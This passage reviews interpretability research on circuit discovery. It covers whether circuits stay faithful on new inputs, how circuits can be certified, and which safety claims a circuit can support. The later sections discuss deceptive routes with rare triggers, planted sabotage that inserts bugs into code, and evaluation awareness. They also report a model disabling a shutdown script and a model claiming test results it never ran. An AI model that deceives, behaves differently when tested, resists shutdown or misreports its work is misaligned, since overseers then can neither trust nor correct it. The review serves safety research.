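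The first task used strings of matched brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. A small transformer with its keys and queries cut to four dimensions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions diverged considerably. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and an eight-dimensional version failed on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified keys and queries seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions.

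The version with a single best match had the opposite problem. It agreed with the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a researcher who studied it would have overestimated the network. Broader data would not have prevented this, because that simplification doesn't use any data.

Friedman and colleagues also trained models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, counting only characters the original predicted correctly. The gap in agreement between Java and the other languages was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, so a simplification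 may hold for one kind of new input but not another.

One likely cause is that networks represent some information more strongly than they need to and other information only weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping the two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. A search for the smallest circuit runs a similar risk, because it tends to drop parts that matter on only a few inputs. Friedman and colleagues note a similar result from 2019, when pruning image networks for compression did the most harm on a subset of images that people also found hard.

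### Known tasks with altered prompts

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits still work when the prompts are altered. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, for example with three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or single letters instead of names. They extracted a circuit for each variant from GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then ran it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some failures were small.

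| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding what is in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the failures were large. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. Transfer also sometimes worked in only one direction. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for adding two numbers did not work for sums of three.

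These results are good evidence that many circuits work only on a narrow range of inputs. They are weaker evidence for Rai and colleagues' suggestion that the model uses different mechanisms for different variants, since circuits with different edges may share a core. The share of common edges was only modestly lower for pairs that failed in both directions (a median of 45%) than for the rest (about 55%). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives the suggestion some independent support for the indirect-object task, reporting that circuits traced for one prompt at a time cluster by prompt format.

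Pruning on more varied data, the obvious remedy, can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with the box questions and extracted one circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits extracted from each task alone did on their own tasks. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, and 28% with both. A researcher could mistake this combination for one general mechanism.

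Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt, before looking for circuits. This method separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but on the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping.

A circuit can also work on a wide range of inputs because it isn't specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models and found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were highly consistent within most tasks. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit remains a better example of an explanation that holds beyond its data, because it predicted a particular error on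 longer lists.

### A circuit that survives changes to the data

Two recent methods offer mathematical guarantees, but they guarantee different things. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that small changes to the pruning data would not change the circuit. They run any discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep a part only if enough of the runs select it. If $p$ is the probability of leaving out each example and $\tau$ is the required share of runs, the result holds for up to

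$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples, with 99.9% confidence. Their usual setting for images, with $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, gives $r = 1$, so the certificate covers a change to one example. Larger datasets allowed values up to 59.

This rules out circuits that depend on one odd example, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit matches the network on any input. Anani and colleagues test that match separately, and some of their circuits outperform the full network, which is a warning sign. On a set of difficult photographs, the network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit saw only pictures of its own class, so a circuit could score 100% on crocodiles by answering "crocodile" to every picture.

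### A circuit that matches over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify agreement between the circuit and the network. They take a set of images and consider every image that differs from one of them by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$. With the discarded parts fixed at $\alpha$, a circuit $C$ of the network $G$ is input-robust if

$$\left\lVert f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(z)\right\rVert \le \delta$$

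for every image $z$ in that region, where $\delta$ is the largest difference the researcher will accept. The region contains infinitely many images, so nobody can test them all. Instead, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to a verifier. This is a program that calculates limits on what each layer can output. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $2x-1$ must lie between −1 and 1. If the limits on the final difference stay within $\delta$, the property holds everywhere in the region.

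They also certify patching robustness, where the input is one of the original images and the discarded parts may take any set of values that a single image in a region would give them. This is close to Strevens's test, but it doesn't cover every combination of values, because they must all come from the same image.

The search starts with the full network and tries to remove one part at a time. It removes a part only if the verifier can still certify what is left, so the final circuit has the certificate too. The table compares this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled images:

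| Images | Average size, ordinary search | Average size, certified search | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Average time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

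All the certified circuits hold over the region by construction, though they include a few extra parts. In the patching tests, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages held over the region.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish kinds of minimality. A circuit is quasi-minimal if removing at least one of its parts breaks it, and locally minimal if removing any single part does. A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a network must output $x_2$ and does so by taking the exclusive or of three parts, one that outputs $x_2$ and two that output $x_1$. Removing any one part gives a wrong answer, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a circuit that works.

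One pass of the search can avoid such waste if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. In ordinary pruning, adding parts can break a circuit, since restoring one half of a canceling pair can change the answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that added parts never break the circuit when they certify both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and the network can reach any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is demanding, and it fails in the earlier example where two normal activations combine into a point outside the circle.

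A certificate of this kind covers only small changes to chosen images, so it doesn't extend to a photograph of a different crocodile. It also guarantees behavioral faithfulness but not mechanistic faithfulness. The experiments used small image networks because verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Text is harder still, because replacing one word with another is not a small numerical change, and a researcher would have to decide which sentences belong in the region the certificate covers.

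### How hard it is to find a guaranteed circuit

Faster computers may not remove the difficulty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Their local problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that matches the network on one known input. This problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. In their global problem, the circuit must match the network on every possible input. That problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a mismatch on every input.

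Restricting the network to a few layers doesn't make either problem tractable in general, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. An advantage of the local problem is that researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

A quasi-minimal circuit for a known input is easy to find. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so if a researcher deletes parts in a fixed order, some deletion must break the behavior. She can find such a deletion by binary search, which takes about 10 tests for 1,000 parts. The circuit left just before that deletion still works and would fail without the deleted part, though many of its other parts may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

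They also suggest that the gap between the local and global problems partly explains illusions like those Friedman and colleagues found. A simpler explanation is that the simplifications had to match the network only on familiar inputs, so nothing in the procedure favored agreement on other inputs. The complexity results matter more for anyone trying to guarantee that agreement.

The hardness results assume that P differs from NP, along with a similar conjecture about problems in which some quantities stay small. Both are unproven. The results also cover only the worst case among multilayer perceptrons, with circuits made of single neurons, and some of the proofs use only inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. If researchers identified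 such a structure, they could design a search that uses it and prove guarantees for that search.

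## What safety claims need from a subnetwork

Suppose a company is about to release a language model and has a good circuit for how the model answers factual questions. The circuit may be enough to show that the model contains certain parts, but not that it will never deceive anyone. How strong the evidence from the circuit must be depends on the claim the company wants to support.

### Five kinds of claim

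Some safety claims require a researcher to rule out other routes to the same behavior. This is harder than showing that a circuit is complete, because the researcher must also rule out parts of the network that contribute nothing now but could produce the behavior on other inputs or after a change to the model.

| Claim | What it requires | What fixed weights supply |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains a route to the behavior | The parts exist and the mask did not build the ability; if the claim is that the model uses the route, the parts also play the same role in the intact model | The parts exist |
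| The model has no route to a bad behavior | Same role, completeness, no alternative route, and a scope that includes every input of concern | Nothing |
| Watching these parts will catch the behavior | Same role, no alternative route, and a scope that includes the cases to catch | Real parts to watch |
| Editing these parts will have a predicted effect | Same role, and an account of any backups and counterweights, on the inputs the prediction covers | Real weights to edit |
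| The model will behave well on unseen inputs | Everything the absence claim requires, and evidence that the good route keeps working | Nothing |

Fixed weights help most with the first claim. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but writes a page of working instructions after a researcher deletes 26 of its 5,000 attention heads. Specifying which 26 heads to delete takes about 230 bits, enough to encode about 29 characters of plain text. Unless the prompt contained the instructions, nearly all the information in them must have come from the weights. This is a good reason to worry about anyone who can alter the model, even if the intact model always refuses.

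The third and fourth claims require more because monitors and edits act on the intact model. Anyone who predicted the effect of deleting GPT-2 small's name-mover heads without knowing about their backups would have been badly wrong. A monitor on the name-mover heads would also have missed the answer when the backups supplied it.

### From honest answers to no deceptive route

The second claim is the hardest to support. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 factual questions that a model answers honestly and finds a circuit that gives the same answers with everything else ablated. She wants to conclude that the model has no separate route to deceptive answers, meaning answers that contradict what the model internally represents as true. She needs at least six more premises:

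1. **The answers are honest.** They have to match what the model represents as true, and not only what the researcher believes. She can partly test this by asking for the same facts in several neutral ways.
2. **The circuit's parts do the same job in the intact model.** She can test this by comparing activations and swapping them between runs.
3. **No part outside the circuit contributes to these answers, alone or in combination.** She can test single parts and pairs, and use adversarial ablation to look for harmful combinations, but she can't try them all. If another search finds a rival circuit, this premise may be false.
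4. **Any deceptive route would be active on these questions.** She can't test this on the questions themselves, because a route that is idle on all of them changes nothing there.
5. **Deception would have to occur within a single answer.** A model with tools could instead leave itself notes and act on them later. She can test the settings she thinks of.
6. **The model she studied is the one people will use.** She can check that the weights are identical, but users will give the model instructions she never tried.

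The fourth premise is the main weakness. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the model has a deceptive route that stays idle on the 10,000 questions, and let $E$ be her finding that a small circuit reproduces the honest answers. An idle route affects none of the outputs that guide the search, so the search should find much the same circuit either way:

$$\frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)} \approx 1.$$

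Her finding therefore gives her almost no reason to change her mind about $R$. A more faithful circuit for the same questions wouldn't help.

Real models can behave differently when given instructions that plain questions leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) pushed it to, the model sometimes endorsed conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landing was fake. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that the claims were false but judged the request to be low in harm. A circuit for answering ordinary questions about the moon landing may not contain anything that responds to such a prompt.

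The researcher can put a number on the fourth premise if her questions are a random sample of real use. If a share $q$ of real inputs activates the route, the chance that $n$ questions include at least one such input is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require about 3 million questions. Even then, a model that detects tests might behave differently during them. A certified circuit would replace sampling with a guarantee, but only for the region of inputs that the certificate covers.

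Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, uses a similar quantity. It calls misalignment coherent to the extent that a large share of possible inputs would trigger it, and context-dependent if only a narrow set would. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but easier for an audit to find, and it treats a clean audit as weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment.

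Even if there were no separate route, the model could still deceive people. The circuit for honest answers might output whichever answer earlier parts of the model support most strongly. If an instruction shifted that support to a false answer, the same circuit would output the false answer.

### Searching for the bad route directly

The researcher could instead learn a mask that makes the model give deceptive answers. If she finds one, the mask may have built the deception itself, so she needs a control such as the nonsense task. If she finds none, the value of that result depends on how often her search finds routes that do exist. Suppose she starts with a probability $p$ that there is a deceptive route, and her search finds such routes with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. After a failed search, the probability is

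$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, a search with $d = 0.9$ reduces it to about 1%, while a search with $d = 0.5$ reduces it only to about 5%.

Researchers can estimate $d$ by planting bad behavior in a model and asking others to find it. By April 2026 Anthropic had tested its audits, which combine many methods, in four such exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three. In the fourth, researchers had trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, but Anthropic's separate monitoring of model activity caught it. The fifth premise also fails in this case, because questions asked in separate sessions would never have triggered the bugs. An absence claim based on pruning needs a similar record of what pruning finds and misses.

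### Where a partial explanation is enough

A partial or partly false explanation can still be useful if someone checks the result by other means. The Mythos 5.1 card gives an example using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words. An early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one of them "wins decisively" in its test runs. The tool's descriptions of the activations at that point indicated that the model had never run the test. Anyone can confirm this without the tool, because the model had no way to run code in that chat. The descriptions were therefore useful whether or not they captured how the model came to write the sentence.

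A how-possibly circuit can similarly suggest a test. If masking a few heads makes a model reveal a password, the researcher can look for prompts that make the intact model reveal it. An idealized circuit is also enough to choose a test. For example, Gao and colleagues' hand-adjusted bracket circuit led them to try long lists.

Partial understanding can also guide an edit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misalignment on the existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing them. To make it less aware of being tested, researchers computed the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%.

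They had only a rough idea of how the model recognized tests, yet they showed that the perfect score was unreliable, though not that 8% was the true rate. Several other edits also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to blackmail as the successful edit did. The DeepMind team says that a core difficulty is telling reduced awareness from side effects of the edit.

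The same methods are inadequate when nobody can check what they missed. If a company says an edit removed a behavior everywhere, it is making an absence claim, which success on the tested prompts doesn't establish. A monitor with a known error rate can be one of several safeguards, but if it is the only safeguard against an irreversible action, the company needs a complete how-actually account of the routes to that action.

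### How Anthropic weighs internal evidence

In Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, evidence from inside the model plays a supporting role. Anthropic says it is further reassured by a "limited amount" of such work on recent models, but it mainly guards against a model that behaves well only in tests by monitoring its own staff's real use. It also suppressed signs of test awareness in the model, as it had for Sonnet 4.5. This modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic counts the result as some evidence against hidden misalignment, but concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect such misalignment.

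Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to an absence claim. It argues that severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is "very unlikely", citing experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, the training process, and the alignment assessment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This weaker claim is sensible because tests tend to miss rare triggers.

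In June, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes how another Claude model used the natural language autoencoder to look for places where Mythos 5.1's internal state differed from what it wrote. In some cases, Mythos 5.1 seemed to have chosen a harmful action before it reasoned about whether to take it. In others, it seemed to treat a conversation as a graded exercise without saying so. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these cases.

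This evidence comes from readouts rather than circuits. Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the results are more informative about known incidents than unknown ones. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so applying the findings to the released version requires the sixth premise. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than to anything it had found inside a model.

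By November the readouts had become a regular measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post fairly criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The scores come from a judge model that assesses readouts, but saying that awareness "shapes" a choice is a causal claim. To support it, researchers should change the internal state and observe what the model does.

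### The difference in scale

The best-understood circuits come from models much smaller than deployed ones, such as GPT-2 small. Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count of Claude Mythos 5, according to the news report *Behold Mythos!*, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much larger it is. A deployed model with a trillion weights would be about 8,500 times as large as GPT-2 small and 77 times as large as CodeLlama-13B, which Bhaskar and colleagues pruned.

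Circuits have become simpler, though. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's sparse-model paper, counts 1,664 channels in the indirect-object circuit (26 heads with 64 channels each). His team explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be interpretable.

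Gao also says that randomly chosen neurons and connections in these sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. This matters little for a claim about closing quotation marks, but an absence claim covers the whole model, including parts nobody can interpret. Deployed models also act over many steps and use tools, so the relevant computation extends beyond the single next-word prediction that most circuits explain.

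### Full understanding or useful results

Gao thinks researchers should still aim for full understanding. A scheming model, which pursues hidden goals while appearing cooperative, may be hard to distinguish from an honest one by its behavior. He compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail on future models.

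Gao believes that researchers can measure progress toward this goal. They can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanation and check whether performance drops, or they can apply causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. He sees this as evidence that the field has plenty of room to improve. The zero scores also mean that no current circuit comes close to what an absence claim requires.

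He accepts that sparse training can't scale to the largest models, but hopes that researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that the goal is attainable, because answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter adds that self-repair and negative heads make even approximate answers hard to trust. Another commenter asks what would follow if researchers could explain a model's behavior on each small region of inputs but had no single explanation for all of them. An absence claim would still hold if each explanation ruled out the bad route in its own region and the regions together covered every input of concern.

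Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind used to pursue complete reverse-engineering, now favors partial understanding that is useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents the work on Sonnet 4.5 as a leading example of this approach. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team wants researchers to judge their methods on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal. One such task is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it.

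The team's experience is a good argument for this approach. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It measured how accurately these features reconstructed the original activations, but struggled to say what a better score meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on the features would work better on new kinds of data. The prediction mostly turned out to be false.

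Simple methods can also be enough to explain a behavior. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers didn't need a circuit to explain the behavior here, though resistance in other settings could have other causes.

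*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who have to beat simple baselines will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding, and that tools that describe activations in words can produce descriptions of thoughts the model never had. The DeepMind team recognizes the general danger, warning that a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

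Nanda's standard is the right one for alarms and edits, because people can check whether they worked. For a claim that a model has no deceptive route, a proxy task can only measure how often a method detects planted examples. That detection rate is less informative the more a real deceptive route would differ from the planted ones. Fully understanding the model would remove the reliance on planted examples, but only if that understanding covered the parts that currently look like noise. Until then, a company that makes such a claim should publish the detection rate behind it and keep safeguards that would still work if the claim were false.
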